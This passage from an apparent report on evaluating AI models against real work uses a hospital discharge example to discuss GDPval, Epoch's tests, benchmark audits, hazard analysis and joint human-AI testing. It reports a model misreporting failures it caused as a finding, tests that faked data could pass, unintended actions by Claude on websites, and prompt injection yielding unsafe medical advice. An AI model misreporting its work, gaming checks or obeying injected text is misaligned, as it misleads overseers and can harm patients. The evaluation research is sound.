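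The calculation depends on knowing the real share of discharges that involve stopped medicines. If it were one in five, the overall rate would be 1.4 percent. The search can also introduce a bias, because software that looks for the word "stopped" will miss a patient whose physician wrote "hold for now", and the model may do worst on the missed records. Reading a small random sample of discharges by hand would show roughly how many the search misses.

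The hospital chose the cases built from reported incidents because something had gone wrong, so they are probably harder than a random sample of similar discharges, and nobody knows what share of the ward's work they represent. Adding them to the table would exaggerate the risk. The hospital could instead keep them as a fixed set that every new version of the model has to pass, and estimate rates from random samples of each kind of discharge.

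### Rated examples and the law school admission test

A project on American lawyers used incidents to measure performance rather than to write test cases. Law schools choose students largely by college grades and the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests reading and reasoning. The law professor Marjorie Shultz and the psychologist Sheldon Zedeck wanted to know whether other tests would better predict how well people practise law.

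Shultz and Zedeck began by asking what good lawyers do, as they describe in *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*. More than 2,000 people, including lawyers, judges, clients, law students and teachers, took part across the project's phases. Interviews and focus groups produced 26 factors in effective lawyering, such as writing, negotiation and diligence, and more than 700 examples of behaviour. People rated the examples from poor to excellent, and the examples became reference points on the scales for judging lawyers.

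The researchers then assembled tests that might predict those ratings. According to NALP, an association for legal careers professionals, three were existing questionnaires about personality and motives, and most of the others were new or adapted. In one new test, people read descriptions of awkward situations and identified the best and worst responses. In a biographical inventory, they reported past behaviour, such as how often they had attended workshops to become better students.

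About 1,100 graduates of two California law schools took the tests. They had graduated between 1975 and 2006, and each named two peers and two supervisors who could rate their current work, according to the California Bar Journal. The graduates also rated themselves.

| Measure | Correlation with first-year law grades | Correlation with rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 0.42 | Related to 8 of 26 factors, 2 of them negatively; highest 0.15 |
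| LSAT and college grades combined | 0.42 | Related to 10 of 26 factors, 2 of them negatively; highest 0.17 |
| Situational judgment test | Did no better than the LSAT | 0.25 overall; related to 24 factors |
| Biographical inventory | Did no better than the LSAT | 0.38 overall; related to 24 factors |

With a correlation of 0.38, about 62 of every 100 people in the top half on the biographical inventory would also be in the top half on rated effectiveness. For the LSAT's best factor, the figure would be about 55. The number of factors is less impressive than it seems, because with 1,100 people even a correlation of 0.06 is statistically significant.

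The LSAT was at some disadvantage because the law schools had already used it to select these people, so low scorers were missing. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the LSAT still predicted first-year grades fairly well in the same project. The test seems to measure something that matters more in law school than in practice.

A bigger problem is that the study was concurrent, meaning that it measured the lawyers' test performance and their work at about the same time. Many had taken the LSAT decades earlier, so the new tests were taken much closer in time to the work they were meant to predict. Years of success may also have shaped how the lawyers answered questions about themselves. They knew the results were for research only, whereas law school applicants would have a reason to present themselves well. The lawyers also chose their own raters, who were probably friendly. A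 predictive study would test applicants before law school, admit them without using the new scores, and follow them into practice.

Limited evidence suggests that the advantage might shrink in such a study. *Who will be a good lawyer?*, a 2011 blog post about the project's full report, says that the new tests were less strongly related to effectiveness among current students, and that the LSAT was the clearest predictor when the researchers analysed all the measures together. Inside Higher Ed reported that Berkeley called for more research and hoped for a national trial. Law schools have kept relying heavily on the LSAT, which Gharakhanian (2023) attributes mainly to accreditation rules and national rankings.

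The new tests would be of little use for a language model because it has no record of attending workshops. The rating scales are easier to adapt. The hospital could collect real drafts ranging from excellent to dangerous, have physicians rate them independently, and keep the ones they agree on. Graders could then compare each new draft with these examples, which would give them a firmer standard than the words "good" or "unsafe".

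## What AI evaluations built on occupational tasks have measured

In GDPval, the best-known evaluation of AI on occupational tasks, graders also score a model's work by comparing it with an example, in this case a human expert's work on the same task. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, and other groups have since built on it or tried to replace it.

### How GDPval chooses and grades its tasks

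OpenAI's researchers started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5 percent of US GDP. In each sector, they picked up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks listed in O*NET were digital. This gave them 44 occupations.

Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a document or spreadsheet. Other people in the same occupation then compared the expert's product with a model's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie.

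In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work that matched or beat the expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. That figure is more than a year old and is weak evidence of how current models perform. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) describe GDPval as still the most popular general-purpose benchmark in announcements of new models. But they consider it inadequate for the newest models because OpenAI designed its tasks before AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, were common.

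A win rate is poor evidence about risk. A model that matches or beats the expert 80 percent of the time might lose the rest because of clumsy formatting or advice that would bankrupt a client. OpenAI therefore had experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing outputs were. They most often judged the work usable but weaker than the expert's. They rated a little under 30 percent of the losing outputs as bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent as catastrophic, a label for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

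To use a figure like this, the hospital would have to convert it to a rate per draft. If a model lost 300 of 1,000 comparisons and 3 percent of those losses were catastrophic, that would be 9 catastrophic outputs per 1,000 tasks. The true number could be higher, because an output can be better than the expert's overall and still contain a dangerous mistake. The severity ratings also don't affect the win rate, so a newer model could score higher while making catastrophic mistakes more often.

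GDPval's public tasks come with rubrics that list points for graders to check, but these can omit some of a task's requirements. Hua and colleagues examined one task in which the model acts as a federal grant manager and writes a tool for assessing the risk of funding an applicant. The rubric covers presentation, length, topics and citations of the federal rules. The instructions also require the tool to work for every type of applicant and to treat conflicts of interest differently from other topics, but the rubric covers neither requirement. Experts who compare two finished tools might notice if one fails to meet these requirements, since they judge the whole product.

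### A record of what the score covers

Hua and colleagues propose that designers of such benchmarks publish a one-page record with four fields. For the first field, they sorted thousands of O*NET's task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as advising, inspection and record-keeping. The table shows the completed record for a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, and for an invented version of the hospital's discharge test.

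| Field | What it records | APEX-SWE upload task | Hospital's discharge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work | Carrying out a procedure; record-keeping | Advising; record-keeping |
| Tested setting | Materials, tools, role and starting point | A file of users, login details and a simulated cloud service; ends before deployment | Ward record and list of medicines taken at home; ends before the physician's review |
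| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working script, and an uploaded copy whose rows match the file | A full list of medicines, with a reason for each change |
| Evaluated result | What the score covers | The script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right format in the right place | The stopped tablet is absent and the plan includes a blood pressure check |

The evaluator then compares the last two rows. Hua and colleagues call it an evaluation gap when the instructions or the benchmark's own claims require something the score doesn't cover. The designers should then either add a check or claim less. Sometimes a requirement comes only from the wider job. For example, a real grants office would have someone sign off the risk tool and file it, but GDPval's designers never claimed to test that. The benchmark then needs no change, but nobody should cite its score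 as evidence about the whole grant process.

The hospital's test is also incomplete, because its scoring rule covers only one tablet, while the family doctor needs a reason for every change of medicine.

A gap can also undermine a benchmark's main claim. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about old US Treasury Bulletins, and its designers say it tests reasoning grounded in those documents. One question requires the model to compare defence spending reported in 1940 and 1953 after adjusting for inflation. Only the final number counts towards the score, so a model that remembered the answer from its training would get the same credit as one that found the right figures and did the calculation.

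#### The APEX-SWE audit

The APEX-SWE task in the table requires the model to write a script that copies a local file called users.csv to a dated location in cloud storage. Six automated tests check the result. Hua and colleagues ran the tests on the benchmark's correct solution and on three faulty versions of it. One faulty version uploaded five dummy users, another uploaded only the first row of the file, and the third scrambled every email address. All four scripts passed all six tests. After the researchers added one check comparing the uploaded rows with the original file, the correct solution still passed and the three faulty versions failed.

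The researchers then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type, which involve connecting cloud and business software. The tests check everything in the main product that the source data determine in 12 tasks, only some of it in 10, and none of it in 3. So in 13 of the 25 tasks, a model could deliver altered data and pass every test. One of these tasks is to archive customer support tickets. A script that never accesses the ticketing system, uploads an empty table and reports that it archived no tickets passes all 14 of its tests.

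Two of the researchers classified the tasks separately and agreed on 21 of the 25. After the two settled their disagreements and clarified their definitions, a third researcher agreed with them on every task, although they had refined the definitions on those same tasks. The researchers ran faulty scripts for only two tasks and judged the others from the code. The audit shows that a pass is weak evidence that the data are right, but it doesn't show that any model has passed by altering data.

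Of the 13 tasks with incomplete checks, 11 produce a collection of records, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value. The hospital's discharge plans are also collections, since each one lists many medicines.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has tested AI models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, research design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

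Epoch tested the models on its own work and by its own standards, so its test is close to the local study that could replace the licensing exam in the hospital's argument.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the rubric items on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. For instance, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but drew a chart too cluttered to communicate much, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

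Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, even though those two lead Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks.

One of the October failures is particularly relevant to risk. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own setup had caused them. Someone who read only the finished report could easily have believed it. A grader using a rubric that gave credit for stating a clear finding would have rewarded the mistake, so graders have to look at how the model did the work as well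 as what it submitted.

Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier items, such as suggesting a promising research question, and missing the harder ones, such as designing an experiment that could answer it. The score of 65 percent therefore doesn't mean that the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models do well lowers the average score even if the models haven't changed. This is fine for finding out what models still can't do, but a hospital that wants to know the overall risk should keep the easy tasks in the test and weight them by their share of the work.

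Eleven tasks are also too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if a model had completed all 11 to the required standard, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 24 percent.

#### Partial credit and finished work

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger evaluation, shows the difference between partial credit and finished work more clearly. It used 615 questions from 238 business school cases. In one, the model must advise a hospital's chief medical officer on whether to promote an excellent clinician who doesn't fit the hospital's collaborative culture. An automated process turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and a language model graded the answers against it.

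Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4 percent with partial credit but met every item on the checklist for only 49.6 percent of questions. Requiring every item can by itself produce a gap this large, since a model with an 88 percent chance of meeting each of six unrelated items would meet all six only about 46 percent of the time. The stricter rule also widened the difference between the best and worst of the three models tested from 6.8 to 17.6 percentage points.

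The models in this comparison are no longer the strongest. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter score may also be too harsh, because a good answer to an open question doesn't always need everything in the instructor's solution. The bigger problem for the hospital is that every item has equal weight, as every step did in the military's hands-on tests.

### Profiles of mental demands

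GDPval and Epoch test whole tasks, so their results apply most directly to similar tasks. Another approach is to measure the mental abilities that a task requires and use them to predict how a model will do on untested tasks. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the high jump. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that they will fail at three. A success rate of 85 percent is little help unless we also know how high the bar was.

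Their method uses 18 capabilities, including working memory and the ability to understand what other people are thinking. For each one, the researchers wrote a scale from 0 (a question doesn't need the capability) to 5 (it needs more of it than most people have). A language model used these scales to label questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers then gave the questions to six AI systems and estimated how much of each capability a question must demand before a system's performance breaks down. They also had 410 employees in six fields judge how important each capability was to their work. A suitability score combines the two sets of results.

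The researchers would have preferred to measure workplace tasks on the same scale from 0 to 5, but they considered this impractical because employees would have had to label every instance of their work, and most jobs have no ready collection of tasks that software could label for them. Employees instead weighted each capability by its importance relative to the others, which doesn't show how much of it the task needs.

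A weighted average can hide a weakness that matters for safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that a task depends on three capabilities with weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent. System A has levels of 5, 5 and 2, and System B has a level of 4 in all three. A has the higher weighted average, 4.4 to 4.0, but if the task needs a level of at least 3 in the last capability, A will usually fail it. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using their scores to choose where to run a pilot, not to replace one.

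Older schemes for rating the abilities that jobs require have a different weakness. O*NET's list of skills, for example, emphasises what distinguishes one worker from another, so it pays less attention to basic abilities that nearly every adult has but an AI system may lack.

Cognitive task analysis also looks for mental demands, but its results are much more specific. The hospital's interview with the ward pharmacist revealed a check on medicines missing from the drug chart, while a capability profile might record the same task as needing memory and reasoning. The evaluator can write a test case from the interview but not from the profile, but can't use the interview to make predictions about tasks that never came up. The profile may also be poor at distinguishing tasks, since Prunty and colleagues found that different workplace activities relied on largely the same core capabilities.

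They argue that a weaker system whose failures follow a known pattern can be easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. This argument is useful even without the scores. If the hospital's model made mistakes only when the ward notes conflicted with the home list, software could send those drafts to a pharmacist. If its mistakes were random, someone would have to check every draft equally closely.

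### The dispute over which work to sample

GDPx is a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its designers, Kan and colleagues, object to how GDPval samples the economy. They argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the strongest models are worth their cost, so a benchmark based on shares of GDP or on O*NET's occupations covers the wrong fields. They chose 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

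GDPx has 206 tasks, which SemiAnalysis made with 14 specialised data companies. The best model scored 12 percent when the benchmark came out at the start of November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4 percent.

GDPx is meant to tell strong models apart. Very hard tasks are useful for that, but they can't show how often a model would fail in ordinary work. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 19.3 percent, for example, doesn't mean that it would fail at four-fifths of the everyday work of lawyers and biologists.

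Neither side of this dispute chose its sample with risk in mind. Wages and revenue show what work is worth to the people who pay for it, but mistakes often harm someone else. A sample based on wages could easily include few tasks from a rare, poorly paid activity in which an error can kill, just as weighting by frequency alone gave the hospital's infection task one case in 200. GDPx has no government tasks, although a model that wrongly rejected benefit claims could hurt a great many people. GDPval's approach is easier to adapt because it starts from a list of occupations that covers the whole economy. An evaluator could keep the list and replace total wages with an estimate of how many people each occupation's mistakes could harm, and how badly.

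The two aims also lead to different treatment of refusals. Some developers add safety classifiers, which are filters that block requests they judge dangerous, and these lower their models' GDPx scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that excludes those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, where nearly every model had scored zero at launch. They think either ranking could be called correct, since refusals limit a model's usefulness but reveal little about its intelligence. The hospital has less reason to hesitate about counting refusals against a model, because refusing to draft a plan that a patient needs is an omission, however good the plan would have been.

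### Decisions, past failures and harm

These evaluations have mostly adopted two parts of the older methods, taking tasks from real jobs or professional training and grading the results against an expert's work or standards. Both steps give them much better content evidence than a licensing exam has.

These evaluations make less use of interviews about decisions. GDPval relies on tasks and products that experts wrote themselves, and the business school checklists come from instructors' written solutions. These materials probably have omissions, since the surgeons were also experts trying to be thorough and still omitted most of their decisions while teaching. In a short interview, the evaluator could ask the expert who wrote each task which detail a beginner would miss and what change in the facts would reverse the answer, then write a second version of the task with that change.

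Evaluators also make little use of past failures when choosing tasks. Epoch discovered during the test that GPT-6 Astra had misread an experiment, and it could now plant a similar setup error in a new task to see whether other models notice it. Evaluators could find many more such cases by asking people who already use the models at work what has gone wrong.

The main scores largely leave out harm. GDPval's experts rated severity separately from the win rate, the business school checklists weight every item equally, and Epoch reports the share of items met. NOHARM gives severe errors more weight, but its designers chose their cases without a formal job analysis. An evaluator could add severity to GDPval or Epoch's tests without writing new tasks, by having experts decide in advance how much harm would follow if each rubric item were wrong or missing.

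## Failures that a study of human work does not reveal

The most serious objection to using the older methods for AI is that a language model can fail where a competent person would not. A test built by these methods reflects what people do, even when it draws on interviews, past failures and severity ratings. Pharmacists can't describe a mistake that nobody in their profession has made, so a test based on their accounts will probably leave it out.

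The objection applies least to the critical incident technique, because the hospital's incident form records the model's own failures. Courts exposed invented citations this way. But an incident report comes only after the failure.

### Irrelevant wording

A physician should give the same advice whether a patient describes a rash calmly or in a panic. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians and language models do so. They had a model rewrite cases from four sets of medical questions. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender, after the researchers had screened out cases with gender-specific medical terms. Others made the description more emotional or more hesitant. Ten physicians and five models then made three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see someone in person, and whether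 they needed a test, scan or referral.

The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians (90.5 percent). With emotional wording, its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points.

A rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts and make a different answer reasonable. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

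| | Average change in accuracy after rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

This selection makes the physicians look better because it keeps the cases on which they were consistent, but it doesn't explain the models' losses. MedGemma had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but was the most stable model, so a high score on cleanly written cases doesn't guarantee stability. All five models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse.

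### Hidden instructions and unintended actions

Hospital staff know that they don't have to obey a sentence in a scanned letter. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and can confuse the two. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an attack in which the model treats an input as instructions instead of data. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) added hidden instructions to simulated patients' messages and got unsafe advice from commercial models in most trials.

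They did not test instructions hidden in documents, which are the more likely danger for a model that reads referral letters. The hospital could test for this by adding a harmless instruction to a practice record, such as a request to include a particular word, and checking whether the word appears in the draft. A job analysis would probably not suggest this test, because physicians wouldn't think to list resisting such instructions as a task.

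Models that can act as well as write may also do things nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, which have had minimal real-world impact to date.

### The same error at every site

If 50 hospitals use the same model, all of them are exposed to its weaknesses. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* recounts two earlier examples from medical AI. A sepsis prediction tool was already in wide use when independent researchers found that it performed much worse than its developer had claimed and gave many false alarms. Several sites used IBM's Watson for Oncology even though it recommended unsafe cancer treatments.

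Buying different models may help less than hospitals expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 568 forecasting questions, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

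Random choice is a weak baseline for these comparisons. A wrong answer that tempts one careful reader will tempt others, so people who miss the same question would also tend to agree. Physicians also share textbooks and training, which makes their errors overlap. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on what we assume independence looks like and on which models and questions we include. Kim and colleagues compared the models with chance, not with people, so their figures don't show that models' errors overlap more than people's do.

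The overlap still matters if the hospital wants a second model to check the first, because the second model will approve some errors it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves. Reports from other hospitals are a more independent source of warning. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

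### Watching the AI do the job

An evaluator can find many of these failures by watching the model do the task. If physicians grade a random sample of drafts in full, they will catch a common failure whether or not anyone predicted it. To find rarer failures, the evaluator has to vary the conditions.

For example, the hospital could take 300 old discharge records, have someone reword the ward notes without changing the facts, and count how often the proposed medicines change. It would also need to run the original records twice, because a model can give different answers to identical input. If the medicines change in 4 percent of the repeated runs and 9 percent of the reworded ones, the wording accounts for about 5 percentage points. Software can pick out the drafts that differ, so physicians would judge only about 27 reworded drafts. The test takes little work, but it covers only the changes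 the evaluator thought to make.

The hospital still needs the older methods to interpret the results. Its interviews and severity ratings show that listing the same medicines in a different order is harmless, while restarting a tablet that the ward stopped could cause another fall. The hospital also uses them to choose which records to reword. These methods can supply realistic cases and a standard for judging them, but a model that passes every test drawn from human mistakes may still make different ones.

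### When the professional becomes a checker

The hospital's physicians used to write discharge plans, but with the model they will mostly check them. A job analysis from the year before would have described the work of writing plans, so it could have missed the errors physicians make when checking them.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, but argues that this review can't serve as a failsafe. Suppose an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule as probably cancerous and the physician thinks it is a harmless cyst. Overruling the tool means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool was right. Accepting its finding could mean an unnecessary biopsy. Physicians who write their own plans don't face this pressure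 to accept a tool's judgment.

The AI's text may also affect how people judge a case. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that people's treatment decisions shifted when they read AI-generated versions of clinical cases. This may be because the AI left out or obscured relevant details. A physician who reads only the AI's version could not detect such an omission.

There is little research on the new job of working with AI. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, describes one meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models in which the combined workflow sometimes performed better, but the estimates were very imprecise. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* identified 13 reports on AI systems that met its criteria for acting with some independence, of which only two evaluated nurses and AI working together on live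 tasks.

#### The Ohio State study

A 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University provides some of the most direct evidence on what happens when the AI is wrong. It involved 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant monitored patients remotely and rated their concern about each one on a scale up to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest.

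Each participant reviewed ten real intensive-care cases from the past. The display always showed the patient's details, vital signs and lab results. The researchers varied the help from the AI in four ways:

- no AI help;
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care;
- annotations highlighting data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

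When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI, according to the researchers' account in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The university gives the gain as 50 to 60 percent. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96 to 120 percent worse than without AI.

Performance could fall by more than 100 percent because the researchers measured the change in concern relative to how well participants separated emergencies from other patients without AI. Suppose that, without AI, participants gave emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. If a misleading prediction reduced the gap to zero, performance would have fallen by 100 percent. A fall of 120 percent would make the gap −0.6, so participants would worry more about safe patients than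 about those in danger. They would have done slightly better by guessing, and better still by ignoring the AI.

The annotations were supposed to help people notice a bad prediction, but adding them to the predictions made no significant difference. On their own, their effect was similar to that of the predictions but weaker. Rayo says the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. Participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. They even misjudged cases that nurses without AI found easy, so pairing people with AI did not combine their different strengths.

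About 97 percent of the participants were students, though the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. They rated concern and did not treat anyone. A percentage in a red bar also differs from a written discharge plan, which gives a physician more to check and more text that they might skim. The researchers used these results to recommend a testing method they had developed, so they have some stake in the findings. Still, the study had far more participants than most of their earlier projects, which had 20 to 30.

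The results show what people do after a bad prediction but don't measure how often bad predictions occur. If, to simplify, the AI improves performance by 60 percent in nine cases out of ten and lowers it by 110 percent in the tenth, the average is a gain of 43 percent. An evaluator who reported only that average would hide the fact that the AI had led people to the wrong patient in one case out of ten.

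### Hazard analysis

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to look for dangers in a job that doesn't exist yet. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for complex systems that combine software and people. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions that no longer cover all the causes of accidents. Failure mode and effects analysis, for instance, can miss an accident in which every part works as designed.

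The analysts first name the losses to prevent, such as a patient's death. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process and what information they get back. Next, they ask how each action could be unsafe. Finally, they identify what might cause each unsafe action and how to prevent it. The table applies four standard questions to one action in the hospital, the physician's approval of a draft.

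| How approval could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when needed | A correct plan sits unapproved, and the patient goes home without a blood thinner |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The physician approves a draft that restarts a stopped tablet |
| It comes at the wrong time | The physician approves at noon a draft that the model wrote before the morning's kidney test came back |
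| It ends too soon | The physician reads the first page of a two-page list |

In the third example, nothing malfunctions. The model used the latest information it had, the laboratory reported on time, and the physician found no mistake in the draft. The danger comes from the physician's belief that the draft includes the new test. An expert on the job as it was done before the model could easily miss this, because a physician who writes the plan at noon without a draft looks up the results at the same time.

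In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and a second method to a prototype robot that supports patients during breast X-rays, and found many dangers of this kind. They attribute many of the hazards to poor timing, premature actions and misunderstandings about what the system was doing, rather than to failed components.

STPA can also cover failures of human review. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the example of a caseworker who has the power to overturn an AI's wrong recommendation but doesn't, perhaps because they trust the tool too much. As a result, a citizen loses benefits. The hospital could turn such a scenario into a test by giving physicians a plausible draft with the same kind of error.

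#### Cost and completeness

The method takes a lot of work. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a highly automated system that redesigns a cancer patient's radiation treatment at each session. A team of seven met for an hour a month for a year, and each spent several hours on the analysis between meetings. They identified 119 control actions and 496 ways they could be unsafe. The clinic's existing checks would have caught 257 of these, so the team concentrated on the other 239.

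Most of the unsafe actions came from the way people and the system interacted. The most frequent causes were distraction or forgetting, rushing, and poor training. The clinic responded with new training, team meetings and reviews. However, Foote and colleagues could not measure whether errors fell, because treatments began during the study.

Analysts disagree about how much STPA misses. The *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, describes a case from Leveson's own book in which other analysts found problems that the STPA had missed. A third analysis found more. The hospital should expect its list to be incomplete whichever method it uses. At another clinic with the same radiation system, a year of safety reports revealed several failures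 that an earlier failure mode analysis had missed.

STPA doesn't estimate how often any of these scenarios will happen. It also wouldn't reveal that a model is sensitive to emotional wording unless someone on the team already suspected it. Evaluators can use it mainly to find situations worth testing. A document on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, similarly suggests using test cases drawn from STPA to improve the checking of control-room systems and how operators use them.

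### Interviewing the people who supervise AI

Once physicians have used the model for a while, the hospital could repeat its cognitive task analysis and ask how they check drafts. Interviewers might learn what prompted the ward pharmacist to compare the draft with the drug chart, and whether the pharmacist does so for every patient. The hospital could use the answers to improve the software's display and to write test cases.

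*Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* is a start on this kind of research. In it, nurses say that when they work with AI, they need to be able to compare its output with the patient's symptoms and their own experience, and to spot errors and omissions. The paper does not identify the cues they would use to do this.

These interviews would be as slow as the first set, and choosing whom to interview is harder because nobody has years of experience supervising a new model. Morey and his colleagues say in AI Frontiers that neither professional experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes. People who fail to notice a bad prediction can't explain how to notice one. The hospital could first measure which physicians catch the most planted errors and then interview those physicians.

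### Testing people and AI together

Morey and his colleagues propose a remedy called Joint Activity Testing. Professionals work through cases with the AI's help, including some where the AI does well, some where it does moderately and some where it does badly, and the evaluator reports the results separately for each level of AI performance. Only this approach directly measures what physicians do with a bad draft, a question that NOHARM's physician study left open.

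In the invented example below, physicians without AI make a severe error in 20 of every 1,000 discharge plans. The hospital gets the second column by running the model on a random sample of records, and it gets the third from the joint test.

| Quality of the draft | Drafts per 1,000 | Severe error remains after review | Severe errors per 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 950 | 0.5% | 4.75 |
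| Mediocre | 40 | 3% | 1.2 |
| Dangerous | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 9.95 |

The model halves the number of severe errors, but 40 percent of those that remain come from 1 percent of the drafts. If these dangerous drafts became four times as common, replacing good ones, the total number of severe errors would rise to 21.8, and the hospital would be safer without the model. To see this, an evaluator would need to know both the model's failure rate and how well physicians catch errors.

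The researchers admit that joint testing is slower and more expensive than automated tests and takes expertise to plan. To estimate the 40 percent figure to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital would need roughly 90 independent reviews of dangerous drafts. It can't give physicians 90 dangerous drafts in a row, because they would soon become suspicious and read more carefully than usual. If one draft in 20 were dangerous, the test would take about 1,800 reviews, or 90 hours at three minutes each. Physicians would still see dangerous drafts more often than on the ward, so the test might overstate the share they catch.

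A better model can also make people less careful. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a study in which recruiters with a visibly flawed AI spent longer on each application and checked its claims, while those with a better AI worked faster and relied on it more. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* says the model that performs best alone may not be the best one for people to use. When the vendor releases a new version, the hospital would need to repeat the joint test as well as the tests of the model alone, because the new version may produce fewer dangerous drafts while physicians let more of them through.

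## Checking the evaluation against results in use

The joint test predicted about 10 severe errors in every 1,000 discharge plans, half as many as physicians make without the model. To check this prediction, the hospital has to count severe errors on the ward. A similar count could show whether an evaluation built from the work is more valid than a licensing exam. The argument for the work-based evaluation is so far based mostly on its content, and it also needs evidence that the evaluation's scores predict results.

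### A study that compares the two tests

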